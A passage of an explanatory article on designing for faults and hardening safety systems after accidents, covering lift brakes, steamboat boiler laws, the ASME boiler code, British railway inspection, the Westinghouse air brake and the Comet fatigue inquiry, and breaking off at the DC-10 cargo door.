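# Designing for Fault and Hardening Safety Systems After Accidents

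## How systems are designed for fault and hardened after accidents

Designing for fault means assuming that parts, people and programs will sometimes fail, and building a system so that one failure does not cause a disaster. After an accident or a close call, engineers harden the system by changing it so that the same kind of failure becomes rarer or does less harm. Engineers developed both practices through work on boilers, railways and aircraft, and now apply them to software, automated driving and AI.

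The emergency brake of a lift is a familiar example. In May 1854 the American builder Elisha Otis demonstrated one at the New York Crystal Palace by riding a hoist platform into the air and cutting the rope. Elevator World's *Elisha Otis' "Improved Elevator"* reconstructs the mechanism from press reports of that year. Wooden uprights on either side of the platform carried rows of ratchet teeth. A stiff spring and a set of pads sat at the top of the platform's frame, and the rope's tension kept the pads clear of the teeth. When the rope parted, the spring drove the pads into the teeth and the platform stopped. It fell only a few inches, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' short history *Elisha Graves Otis*.

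The force that lifts the platform also keeps the brake off, so losing that force applies the brake without anyone pulling a lever. Otis assumed that ropes would break and designed the brake to work when they did. Elevator World's *The Other Otis Legend* traces similar gear for mine hoists to 1807 and 1847, before Otis.

### From fault to accident

A widely used vocabulary for describing system failures comes from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures, terms that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A fault is a defect in a part, program, procedure or design that can lead to a failure. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A failure is the event in which the system stops doing what it should.

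A mistake in a billing program's rule for leap years is a fault, and it lies dormant for almost four years. On 29 February the date activates the fault, and the program stores a wrong due date, which is an error. The error has no further effect if a later routine overwrites the date before anyone uses it, but if the bill goes out with the wrong date, the program has failed. The customer's bank may then act on the bill, and the wrong date is an external fault for the bank's payment system, where it can cause another error and failure.

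Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". Under this definition, somebody has to decide what the cause was, and people can disagree. Avižienis and colleagues also recognize that a system can fully meet its specification and still fail because the specification described the wrong thing, in which case the fault is in the specification.

Splitting the chain into links shows where engineers can break it. They can prevent faults or remove them, which Avižienis and colleagues call fault avoidance. They can also estimate how many faults remain and build the system to work despite them, which Avižienis and colleagues call fault acceptance. Avižienis and colleagues argue for using all four methods together, since no single one catches every fault.

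A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable, such as a shaft door standing open with no lift car behind it. An accident is an unplanned event that causes harm or serious loss, such as someone walking through that door and falling. If a colleague catches the person in time, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. An incident is any event that compromised safety, whether or not harm followed, so the term includes both accidents and near misses. Near misses matter because they can expose the same fault as an accident without anyone being harmed.

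A hazard can exist even when every part is working, as with an open shaft door whose hinges are sound. For this reason NASA ran two kinds of analysis on the Space Shuttle, as the National Academies describe. In the bottom-up analysis, NASA examined how each type of component failure would affect the vehicle. In the top-down analysis, it started with a hazard and looked for any conditions that could cause it, including the environment, the crew and interactions between subsystems.

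### The basic design responses

In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, turned the common responses into a checklist of eleven techniques for designers of large aeroplanes. The FAA cautioned that a safe design usually needs two or more of them together. A lift, for instance, has a brake as well as a strong rope.

The strong rope is a safety margin. A rope that can carry several times the heaviest permitted load still holds if it frays a little or people overcrowd the car. An unusual advantage of margins is that the designer does not need to know what will go wrong. The FAA circular recommends them for undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions.

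Otis's brake is fail-safe, meaning that a failure leaves the system in a safe state. A lift is safe once the car has stopped and cannot fall. An aeroplane in flight has no equivalent state because it has to keep flying, so its designers use redundancy, such as a second engine. The FAA's current circular, *AC 25.1309-1B*, defines redundancy as more than one independent means of doing the same job.

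The word "independent" is essential to that definition, because the arithmetic of redundancy is invalid without independence. If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure. Two engines that draw on the same contaminated fuel, for example, can stop together, which is called a common-cause failure. The problem is worse with software. Computers of identical design protect well against a burnt-out chip, since chips mostly burn out one at a time, but if all the computers run the same program, they all share any reproducible fault in it. Avižienis and colleagues hold that the channels need separate designs to protect against that kind of fault.

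Isolation keeps one failure from damaging the rest of the system. *AMJ 25.1309*, the European counterpart of the FAA circular, emphasizes physical separation. If two hydraulic lines run along opposite sides of a fuselage, one flying piece of metal is unlikely to cut both.

A system can sometimes lose a part and keep working at a reduced level, which engineers call graceful degradation. For example, under the US rule for aircraft wheel brakes, no single failure in the brake system may more than double the distance the aircraft needs to stop under braking.

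An interlock blocks a dangerous combination of actions. The architectural historian Lee Gray dates the first one for lift doors to 1859 in *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935*. When the car door was open, cams and springs in Albert Betteley's patented design gripped the control rope, which the operator used to start and stop the lift, so the car could not move.

### The hardening loop

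All of these responses except margins depend on whether the designers anticipated the right faults. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "coverage" for how well the assumed faults match the real ones, and they point out that protective devices can also contain faults.

An accident at a New York factory on 1 February 1861 exposed a gap in the protection Otis's brake provided. Mechanics had just replaced the rope on one of his lifts and had not fastened it properly. The car went up to the fifth floor, took on a load of goods, started down and came off its rope. The brake did not grip until the second floor, when the car was moving so fast that the shock of stopping killed an employee on board. Something had earlier bent the car's frame, which kept the spring from working.

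Each fault alone was survivable. With a working brake, a loose rope causes a drop of a few inches, and a jammed brake does no harm as long as the rope holds. Engineers learn about such combinations largely from accidents like this one, in seven steps: detect, preserve the evidence, investigate, recommend, change, verify, and share. Industries divide the work differently, but the order matters because each step uses the results of the one before.

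Good protection makes failures harder to detect because the system keeps working. An aeroplane with two hydraulic pumps flies normally on one. If no instrument shows that the first pump has stopped, the crew has no reason to check it and may keep flying without a backup. The FAA calls this a latent failure, and its circular counts the time between one moment when the part is known to work and the next. In the New York factory, that interval had no planned end. Cutting an empty car loose a short way above the ground would probably have revealed the bent frame.

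An accident whose cause is unknown shows why evidence needs to be preserved. In April 1857 Hugh Baines, an architect in Manchester, tested his own ratchet brake on a warehouse lift carrying him and three other people. When the ropes were disconnected at the top floor, the brake failed to act and the car fell 60 feet. One person died and two were seriously injured. Gray gives the cause as unknown, so later builders could learn from the case that a ratchet brake had failed, but not which part of it to change.

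For every fault in the Space Shuttle's flight software, the contractor, IBM, recorded the lines of code and software version involved, how long the fault had existed, and why nobody had found it sooner, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). Engineers could use these records years later to investigate questions that nobody had thought of when the faults were recorded.

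Investigators who stop at the first cause they find will often identify a real cause but recommend the wrong repair. Avižienis and colleagues observe that system failures often turn out to involve several faults at once. If the 1861 inquiry had stopped at the rope, mechanics would have tied better fastenings and left the brake useless. It also matters who investigates. Otis himself reported the finding about the frame, and added that he had never guaranteed his lifts to be perfectly safe, since safety depended partly on operators he could not control. Gray takes this as an early public acknowledgement that makers alone cannot keep lifts safe. That reading is fair, but the claim also served Otis's interests. An independent body that neither built, ran nor regulated the system would not have that conflict of interest.

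A finding doesn't oblige anyone to act, so investigators turn it into a safety recommendation, which asks a named body to make a specific change. For example, the finding that frames can bend might lead to the recommendation that the owner test the brake with an empty car after every change of rope. Others can then check whether the owner has done it. Nazaire Struelens, a partner in the New York factory, was injured in February while standing by the second-floor entrance. In March he reached for the control rope, slipped, and fell to his death down the unguarded shaft. An English mill had fitted a shaft gate by 1835, and an American inventor had patented automatic hatches in 1854, but Gray's history mentions no instruction to anyone to fit either.

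Knowledge most visibly goes unused at the step of making the change. Betteley warned in an 1859 patent that friction on a broken rope could hold a ratchet brake off until the car was falling fast enough to destroy the ratchets. In the 1861 accident the brake also acted too late, though for a different reason. In 1865, six years after Betteley's warning, Otis's son Charles patented a governor, a spinning device that applied a brake whenever the car went too fast. The patent alone does not show how many owners installed the governor, or when.

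Then someone has to verify the change, because a repair can introduce a new fault. The fatal fall of 1861 began with routine maintenance. Software engineers repeat their earlier tests after each correction to check for regressions, which are losses of behaviour that used to be correct. New hazards are harder to test for than old behaviour. In the 1920s lift makers introduced powered interlocking doors, which could strike passengers. In 1931 two Westinghouse engineers responded with a light beam and a photoelectric cell that reopened the door when anyone stepped into its path. Verification can also go wrong in a simpler way, as it did when Baines ran a test with four people in the car, although an empty car would have shown the same thing.

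The last step is to share the result with everyone who runs a similar system. Avižienis and colleagues consider checking one's own system for a fault that has caused trouble in somebody else's to be ordinary preventive maintenance. If operators keep their findings to themselves, each may learn the same lesson only after its own accident. Even published designs spread slowly. Miners had safety gear for broken ropes decades before Otis cut his elevator's rope in front of visitors in New York, and a German journal that reprinted his design in 1854 noted that such devices had long been in use.

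### Fixing the instance, the class and the process

A repair after an accident can fix the instance, the class of fault or the process. After the fall of 1861, straightening the bent frame and refastening the rope would fix only the instance, making that lift safe again but leaving every other lift as it was. The governor of 1865 addressed the class of fault. Because it responded to speed, it could catch a car that was falling because of a bent frame, a dragging rope or a cause nobody had yet met. Neither repair would stop a mechanic from handing back a lift with a loose rope and a dead brake. A rule requiring a second person to check the fastening and test the brake before any lift returns to service would fix the process.

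The Shuttle software team made all three levels part of its routine. The National Research Council reports that when the team found a fault, it removed the fault, identified the root cause, eliminated the weakness in the process that had let the fault escape earlier detection, and searched the rest of the software for similar faults. The search is easy to leave out, but improving the process only helps future code, and the old process has usually left other faults in code already in use. NASA's *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, a retrospective on three decades of the work, lists removing those faults as a goal alongside improving the process.

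Another reason to address the process, at least where a failure could kill, is that testing cannot show that software is safe enough. At a failure rate of one in a billion operating hours, a single machine would have to run for about 114,000 years before engineers could expect to see one failure. They can instead examine how people write and check the software, and how many faults that method has let through before. The evidence that this worked for the Shuttle comes largely from IBM's own records and a 1993 presentation to the Research Council's panel, so it is largely self-reported. The work was also expensive, with about 275 people supporting some 420,000 lines of flight code and another 1.4 million lines of software for building and testing it.

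## Boilers, railways and the first safety codes, 1830s to 1930s

The first federal safety law in the United States dealt with exploding boilers on river steamboats. The explosions killed some 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848, according to an estimate quoted in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Nobody could say with confidence why boilers burst, so it was unclear what to change.

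In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The US Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under the physicist Alexander Dallas Bache ran a long series of experiments, which included bursting test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also found that injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and that injecting more water lowered it further. This contradicted another theory, that the water would flash into vapour and burst the shell.

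The team also found that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. A safety valve opens only when the pressure is too high, so it does not protect against metal that has become too weak to hold normal pressure. On the rivers, the metal usually weakened while a boat was at or near a dock. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat stopped, but the fire kept burning. As the water boiled away, it exposed metal to the fire, and the metal softened.

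Few of the people who ran boilers learned of these results. The Institute printed 500 copies of its report and published the findings in its own journal. The findings did not circulate more widely until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

### The laws of 1838 and 1852

The U.S. *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law in July 1838, three months after an explosion on the steamboat Moselle killed 151 people near Cincinnati. It required every steamboat's boilers to be inspected every six months, but the inspector only had to state whether he thought them "sound and fit for use". His only pay for the work was five dollars per inspection, from the boat's owner. Crews had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which let steam out but did not replace the water in the boilers. The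 act also made an explosion evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress set numerical limits for boiler pressure, which had been left to the inspector's opinion. A new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron plates a quarter of an inch thick, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with this one. Every year they filled each high-pressure boiler with cold water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. A boiler that fails under cold water leaks or tears less violently than one that fails under steam. Makers had to stamp their plates with their name and the quality of the iron, and inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach. The feed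 pumps had to keep the water four inches above the flue whether or not the boat was moving, which addressed the danger at the docks. Engineers needed a licence, and could lose it if they failed to tell the inspectors about defects or serious accidents.

Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, traces how engineers resisted having to use one of the new devices, the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which the Treasury introduced under the act.

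The reference entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before the new law. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply only about 240 deaths on the western rivers in the whole of 1852, so the larger toll either includes other waters or is too high. Their series is the better guide to what the laws achieved, because they divide explosions and deaths by the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Averaging their yearly rates gives these results:

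| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 3.4 | 28.6 |
| 1839–1852, after the first law | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| 1853–1860, after the second law | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Both laws look successful on these averages partly because boilers were becoming safer every decade anyway, as builders and crews gained experience. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, the effect of the 1838 law disappeared and the effect of the 1852 law remained. They projected that without the 1852 law, the explosion rate would have been more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. Part of the law's effect was therefore to bring forward an improvement that was already under way.

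Better water gauges and independent feed pumps also spread around 1850, and a statistical model cannot fully separate their effects from the law's. Langlois and colleagues tested for an earlier break, in 1848 or 1850, and found no significant effect, which favours the law as the explanation. They also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, but their model does not test this because it contains no measure of research.

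### The Grover explosion and the ASME code

The steamboat laws did not cover factories. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* complained that boilers on land outnumbered those on water by hundreds to one and had almost no state supervision. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths across the country in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 explosions for the same year. *Steam*, a trade handbook of the period, gives 198 for 1887. Without the number of boilers in use, these counts cannot show whether the average boiler was getting safer, and it is hard to measure what the later factory codes achieved.

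On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, bringing down much of the building, which then burned. The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) puts the toll at 58 dead and 117 injured. The boiler had passed a pressure test when new in 1891, and an inspector had found no defects in December 1904. It also had the fusible plug that Massachusetts law required, a piece of soft metal that melts and lets the steam out if the water runs low. Searchers found the plug unmelted, which is good evidence that the boiler had enough water. It is also evidence against the claim, made a century later in a bulletin of the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, that the boiler had overheated.

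The likely cause was a crack in a lap joint, where one plate overlaps the next and rivets hold them together. The overlap makes the shell slightly out of round, so each rise in pressure pushes it towards a true circle and bends the plate at the joint. This repeated bending starts cracks on the faces where the two plates touch, which nobody can see.

The Locomotive belonged to the insurer whose inspector had passed the boiler, so the insurer had a motive for calling the crack undetectable. Five boiler experts also told the inquest that the crack was undetectable, but three of them worked for insurers. The district attorney found no one criminally responsible and said that moral responsibility lay with whoever had devised the lap-joint boiler. In the previous section's terms, he located the fault in the whole class of boilers.

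Two years later Massachusetts had a Board of Boiler Rules. A boiler explosion still killed 17 people at an ice company near Pittsfield in December 1910 (US Deadly Events, *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*), though it is unclear whether the state's rules covered that boiler. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write rules that every state could use, and published them in 1915 in a 114-page book.

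A boiler code turns past failures into rules that builders can follow and inspectors can check. Weak plates had burst, so the code specifies the steel and its minimum thickness. Pressure had built up behind jammed or overloaded valves, so the code sets requirements for safety valves. Boilers that were sound when new had rusted or cracked, so the states that adopted the code added regular inspection. The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), which reprint the ASME code, required owners to drain, cool and open each boiler once a year for an internal inspection.

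### Calculating the thickness of a boiler wall

Steam at pressure P in a boiler of diameter D pushes the two lengthwise halves of the cylinder apart with a force of P × D per inch of length. Two strips of wall, each of thickness t, hold the halves together, so the stress in the wall is P × D / (2t). The stress along the length of the boiler is only half as large, which is why boilers tend to split along a lengthwise seam, as the Grover boiler did.

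Rivet holes make the seam weaker than solid plate. A boiler of diameter D and plate thickness t should burst at a pressure of 2 × S × t × E / D, where S is the stress at which the steel breaks and E is the seam's strength as a fraction of the plate's. The code then divides that pressure by a factor of safety, which was five for new boilers.

The Grover boiler was 72 inches across, with plates three-eighths of an inch thick. If its steel broke at 55,000 pounds per square inch and its seam kept 70 per cent of the plate's strength, both typical for the time, the bursting pressure would be 2 × 55,000 × 0.375 × 0.70 / 72, or about 401 pounds per square inch. Dividing by five gives a permitted working pressure of about 80. An owner who wanted 100 would need a wall 0.47 inches thick, and so would have to order half-inch plate.

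The safety factor of five allows for poor steel, some rust, careless riveting and a sticking valve, but not for a crack that keeps growing. A crack four-fifths of the way through the seam has used up the whole margin, and in practice the seam fails sooner because stress concentrates at the crack's tip. A thicker plate would only have delayed the failure at Brockton.

The ASME committee therefore required the plates at lengthwise joints on new shells more than 36 inches across to meet edge to edge under riveted straps, which lets the shell stay round. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, attributes the code's prohibition of lap seams to the slow growth of cracks in them. California let existing lap-seam boilers stay in use if they were safe, but capped their pressure. If nobody could establish a boiler's age, the factor of safety had to be at least five and a half.

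### The British railway inspectors and Armagh

In Britain, an act of 1840 allowed the Board of Trade, a government department, to appoint railway inspectors, and it chose them from the army's Royal Engineers. They examined new lines and investigated accidents, and the Board published their reports. For decades they could only recommend changes to lines that were already open, as was later the case for air crash investigators. Ministers worried that railway companies would stop feeling responsible for accidents if the state dictated how to run the lines.

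The inspectors pressed for the same measures year after year. One was block working, which divides a line into sections and allows only one train in each at a time. Under the older time-interval system, staff sent the next train after a set number of minutes, even if the first had not got clear. Another was interlocking, which connects the levers for signals and points so that a signalman cannot clear a signal unless the points are set for the train's route. The inspectors also wanted continuous brakes, which act on every carriage instead of only on the engine and the guard's van. Many companies adopted these measures voluntarily, especially on busy English lines, but others held out because of the cost.

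On 12 June 1889 a crowded Sunday school excursion stalled on a steep climb outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew decided to take the front carriages on and come back for the rest. The train's continuous brake was a simple vacuum brake, which worked only while the carriages were connected to the engine. Once the crew had uncoupled the rear carriages, only the guard's handbrake and some stones under the wheels held them. The front part rolled back slightly as it started and knocked the rear carriages loose. They ran down the hill into the next train, which had left Armagh under the time-interval system, and about 80 people died.

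Before the end of August, Parliament had passed an act that let the Board of Trade order every company to adopt block working, interlocking and, on passenger trains, a continuous brake that applied itself if the connection failed. Such a brake would have held the rear carriages, and block working would have kept the second train in the station. Interlocking would have made no difference at Armagh, but the inspectors had recommended it after many other accidents. Parliament was able to act within weeks because the inspectors' reports already contained tested remedies, which had been available for years to the company that ran the Armagh train.

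### How the automatic air brake works

The American inventor George Westinghouse had patented a brake that met this requirement in 1872. His earlier design sent compressed air down a pipe from the engine to apply the brakes, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. In the 1872 automatic brake, air pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off, so losing pressure applies them.

A compressor on the engine fills a pipe that runs the length of the train. Each carriage has a small air tank, a brake cylinder and a triple valve mounted underneath. The triple valve compares the pressure in the pipe with the pressure in the tank. While the pipe is at full pressure, the valve lets air from the pipe fill the tank and leaves the brake cylinder open to the atmosphere, so a spring holds the brake blocks off the wheels.

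To slow down, the driver lets some air out of the pipe. Suppose the pressure there falls from 70 pounds per square inch to 60. The air in the tank is still at 70, so it pushes the triple valve across. The valve cuts the tank off from the pipe, closes the cylinder's opening to the atmosphere and lets air from the tank into the cylinder, which presses the blocks against the wheels. When the pressure in the tank has also fallen to about 60, the valve closes and holds the brake at that strength. Raising the pressure in the pipe moves the valve back, empties the cylinder and refills the tank.

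If a coupling breaks, the hoses part and air escapes from the brake pipe on both halves of the train. Each triple valve then applies its brake fully, using air stored under its own carriage. Otis's lift brake worked on the same principle, with tension in the rope in place of air pressure in the pipe.

The air brake has limits. Air slowly leaks out of the tanks, so a parked train also needs handbrakes. A driver who brakes repeatedly without giving the tanks time to refill can run short of air. If someone leaves a valve in the pipe closed, the carriages behind it keep their pressure and their brakes do not respond to the driver, but nothing looks wrong until the train has to stop. Crews therefore test the brakes at the rear of the train before it leaves.

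### Codes and new designs

Critics say safety codes address the last accident and lag behind new designs. The collapse of the Tay Bridge in Scotland supports this criticism. The bridge opened in 1878 and fell in a gale on 28 December 1879, killing everyone on the train crossing it. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had made no special allowance for wind. The Board of Trade limited the stress in a railway bridge's ironwork but had no rule about wind. Its inspector passed the bridge after running heavy engines over it, though he wrote that he would like to see a train cross in a high wind. The chief inspector of railways then sat on the court of inquiry, which had to consider his own department's approval of the bridge.

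Engineers in France and the United States were already designing for wind pressures of around 50 pounds per square foot, so the knowledge was available, but the British rules left it out. In 1881 a Board of Trade committee recommended 56 pounds, and the engineers of the Forth Bridge designed to that figure. Brockton is harder for defenders of codes to answer, because no rule or test dealt with a hidden crack. The boiler's fusible plug, fitted because of earlier explosions from low water, worked as intended.

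The committee that wrote the boiler code knew it would go out of date. In its introductory letter, it asked ASME to appoint a permanent body to revise the rules "as the state of the art advances", with public meetings at least every two years. By 2001 the code had passed 16,000 pages, according to ASME. California's orders also allowed unfamiliar designs. The maker of a special type of boiler had to submit its drawings for approval. A new boiler without the ASME stamp needed a joint inspection by two inspectors and a factor of safety of at least six. The extra margin is a reasonable response to uncertainty about strength, but it gives less protection against a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

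Legislatures can lag even further than codes. South Carolina had no boiler law until 2005, ninety years after ASME published its rules. The National Board counts twenty bills over thirty years. The first nineteen failed, largely because companies that used pressure equipment opposed them. The last passed after its sponsors dropped other pressure vessels and limited it to boilers. While it was before the legislature, an explosion in Columbia killed a boiler operator, Tommy Jarvis, and his family helped get the bill passed.

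## Air crash investigation and structures that survive damage, 1940s to 1970s

An airliner's cabin is a pressure vessel, like a boiler, but it has to be light enough to fly. At cruising height the air outside is too thin to breathe, so the aircraft keeps its cabin at a higher pressure, and the skin stretches on every climb and relaxes on every descent. Metal that can carry a steady load for decades may break if the load comes and goes often enough, a failure engineers call fatigue. The British de Havilland Comet, which in May 1952 became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, showed how soon fatigue could break a cabin.

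### The two Comet losses of 1954

On 10 January 1954 a Comet of the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) broke up at about 27,000 feet near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped its Comet services and formed a committee with de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which examined British aircraft for certification. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause but had no proof, so it called for changes wherever it could imagine a weakness, including steel plate around the turbines in case a blade broke loose. Its only recommendation about fatigue concerned the wings. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, at a similar point in its climb, killing 21 people.

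The committee trusted the cabin because De Havilland had put a test section through 18,000 applications of pressure, and the aircraft's planned life was about 10,000 flights. The chairman of the Air Registration Board told the minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested", according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). BOAC had moved directly to repairs while most of the evidence was still on the seabed.

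After the Naples crash, the government withdrew the Comet's certificate and gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a state research centre. The Elba wreck lay 420 to 600 feet down. Navy ships searched for it with a mechanical grab and underwater television, which nobody had used for this before, and by the end of August they had raised about 70 per cent of the aircraft. Investigators used the pieces to rule out several theories. Parts of the cabin had left scratches and paint on the wings in a pattern that made sense only if the wings were still whole when the cabin burst.

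Investigators also suspected the engines, since one had lost its turbine disc. De Havilland's engineers found that the other three were cracked in the same place. They hung a running engine from a pivot, swung it and reproduced the damage. All four engines had cracked at once when the wing flipped over after the break-up.

In June the Farnborough engineers began testing a complete Comet the way inspectors test boilers, by filling the cabin with water and pumping in more to raise the pressure. If they had used air, a cabin failure would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. They submerged the cabin in a tank of water so that the weight of the water inside would not distort it. They raised and lowered the pressure once for each simulated flight and bent the wings to imitate gusts.

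The aircraft had made 1,230 pressurised flights before it was tested in the tank. The cabin split from the corner of a window after another 1,830 simulated flights, for a total of 3,060. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900.

### Why the earlier test misled de Havilland

Farnborough's engineers then measured the strain near the corner of a matching window. They estimated that the stress at the edge was 43,000 pounds per square inch in normal flight. Other known loads raised it to 45,700, about 70 per cent of the 65,000 at which the alloy broke. De Havilland had calculated an average of 28,000 over two or three inches of skin. Both figures could be right, but a fatigue crack starts where the stress is highest.

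If the higher figure was right, De Havilland's test of its cabin section to twice the working pressure should have put 86,000 pounds per square inch on the corner and broken it. The court's technical assessors explained that the metal at the corner had stretched permanently instead. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin, which had not stretched, squeezed the corner, so later pressurisations produced a lower peak stress there. De Havilland then used the same section for its fatigue test, and the earlier strength test had made it last longer than any Comet in service would. The section also had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which may have changed the stresses around them.

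Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced. He thought that if 3,060 flights was a typical life, two aircraft were unlikely to fail at about a third of it. The court answered that structures built to the same drawings can differ in fatigue life by at least nine to one when the stress is high, and these three aircraft differed by little more than three to one. Tye could not name another cause that the investigators had missed. The finding of fatigue in the Elba accident is well supported by the tank test, the wreckage and the elimination of other causes. There was also physical evidence of where the failure began, because a piece of cabin roof that a fishing boat brought up in August had signs of fatigue at a bolt hole by an aerial window. Searchers recovered very little from the Naples accident, so the court relied mainly on its resemblance to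 the Elba accident.

De Havilland promised to use thicker skin, redesign the windows and lower the general level of stress. The Air Registration Board would now want two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a 1956 British rule required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests. This corrected the testing process that had hidden the kind of fault the thicker skin addressed.

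### What each kind of structure assumes about cracks

The Comet was a safe-life design. For such a structure, engineers estimate how many flights a part can make before a dangerous crack forms, allow for variation between parts, and retire the part in time. They assume that no dangerous crack exists before the part is retired. A single test is a poor basis for that assumption. If the lives of Comets varied by a factor of nine and the one tested in the tank was among the strongest, the weakest would have lasted only 340 flights.

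Boeing and other makers were already building airliners such as the 707 on the fail-safe principle. Engineers assume that a crack will appear, so they give the load another path through the structure. Strips of extra metal can also stop a crack or turn it aside. But someone still has to find the broken part before fatigue breaks the part that has taken over its load. In May 1977 a 707 freighter lost its right tailplane on the approach to Lusaka, Zambia, and all six people aboard died. Fatigue had broken the top of a spar, and the inspections in use had not revealed the crack. The back-up member carried the load only for a time. The crack was a latent failure, like the one mechanics missed on Otis's lift in 1861.

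Under damage tolerance, engineers assume that a crack is present from the first flight, in the worst place, and just small enough for the factory's inspectors to miss. The US Air Force had learned the need for this in December 1969, when an F-111 lost a wing after only about a hundred flying hours because a steel fitting had left the factory with a flaw. Estimates of how long sound metal takes to crack could not have accounted for the flaw. The Air Force adopted damage tolerance in the 1970s, and the FAA added it to its rules for new large airliners in 1978.

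The calculation rests on a quantity called the stress intensity, K, which measures how hard the load pulls at the tip of a crack:

K = Y × S × √(πa)

S is the stress, a is the crack length, and Y allows for the shape of the part. The crack runs through the metal when K reaches a limit that engineers measure for each alloy. Below that limit, the crack grows a little on every flight, and for many aluminium alloys the growth is roughly proportional to the cube of the change in K. A crack twice as long therefore grows about 2.8 times as fast. Halving the stress cuts the growth rate of a crack of a given length to an eighth, which is why thicker skin on the Comet could extend its life so much.

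Suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from the smallest size that inspectors can reliably find to the size at which the part breaks. Inspecting every 4,000 flights gives them at least two chances to find it. If each inspection catches nine cracks in ten, two inspections will both miss about one in a hundred. A crack hidden behind a bracket is more likely to be missed, because inspectors can't see it either time.

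Damage tolerance can also fail if engineers plan for one crack and the aircraft has dozens. In 1988, small cracks at many rivet holes in a lap joint linked up on an Aloha Airlines 737. The neighbouring metal that should have stopped the resulting crack was cracked too, and a large part of the cabin roof tore away.

### How a crash investigation works

The Comet inquiry was a public court with barristers, and part of its job was to decide whether anyone had been negligent. It found that no one had, because de Havilland had followed good practice as engineers then understood it. Modern crash investigators leave that question to others. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted common rules for investigations in 1951, as Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Under the annex's present wording, the sole objective of an investigation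 is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

The country where the aircraft crashed normally runs the investigation, but it can hand the investigation to another country, as Italy did with Britain after the Elba crash. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may send accredited representatives with technical advisers. The investigating authority must conduct the investigation independently and have free access to the evidence. A regulator that investigated its own approvals would have the same conflict of interest as the railway inspector who sat on the Tay Bridge inquiry.

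Investigators also depend on people who are not independent, because nobody knows an aircraft as well as its maker. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lets manufacturers, airlines and unions join an investigation as parties if they can supply technical knowledge, but bars lawyers and insurers. Parties may propose findings, but the board writes the analysis itself. A manufacturer therefore has more opportunity to argue its case than a victim's family does, and the arrangement is safe only if the board has enough expertise to check what the parties tell it.

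Investigators in 1954 had to reconstruct the Comet's last minutes from wreckage partly because it carried no flight recorder. David Warren, an Australian scientist who had joined discussions of the Comet losses, proposed that year that airliners should record what the crew said. Later aircraft carried two recorders in cases built to survive a crash, one for cockpit sound and the other for height, speed and other measurements. Annex 13 restricts the release of voice recordings and witness statements for purposes other than accident investigation, though a national authority can order their release if the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

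The NTSB ends an investigation by stating a probable cause, its judgement of what best explains the accident. This single statement can draw attention away from everything else that went wrong. Annex 13 asks for causes, contributing factors or both. Safety recommendations matter more for prevention, and investigators can send them before the final report, as soon as they see a danger.

### The DC-10 cargo door

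The NTSB did that in 1972, after a near-disaster involving a DC-10, a wide-bodied airliner made by the American company McDonnell Douglas. Many aircraft doors are plugs, larger than the opening they fill, so cabin pressure holds them shut. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, which left more room for freight but required latches to hold them shut against the pressure.

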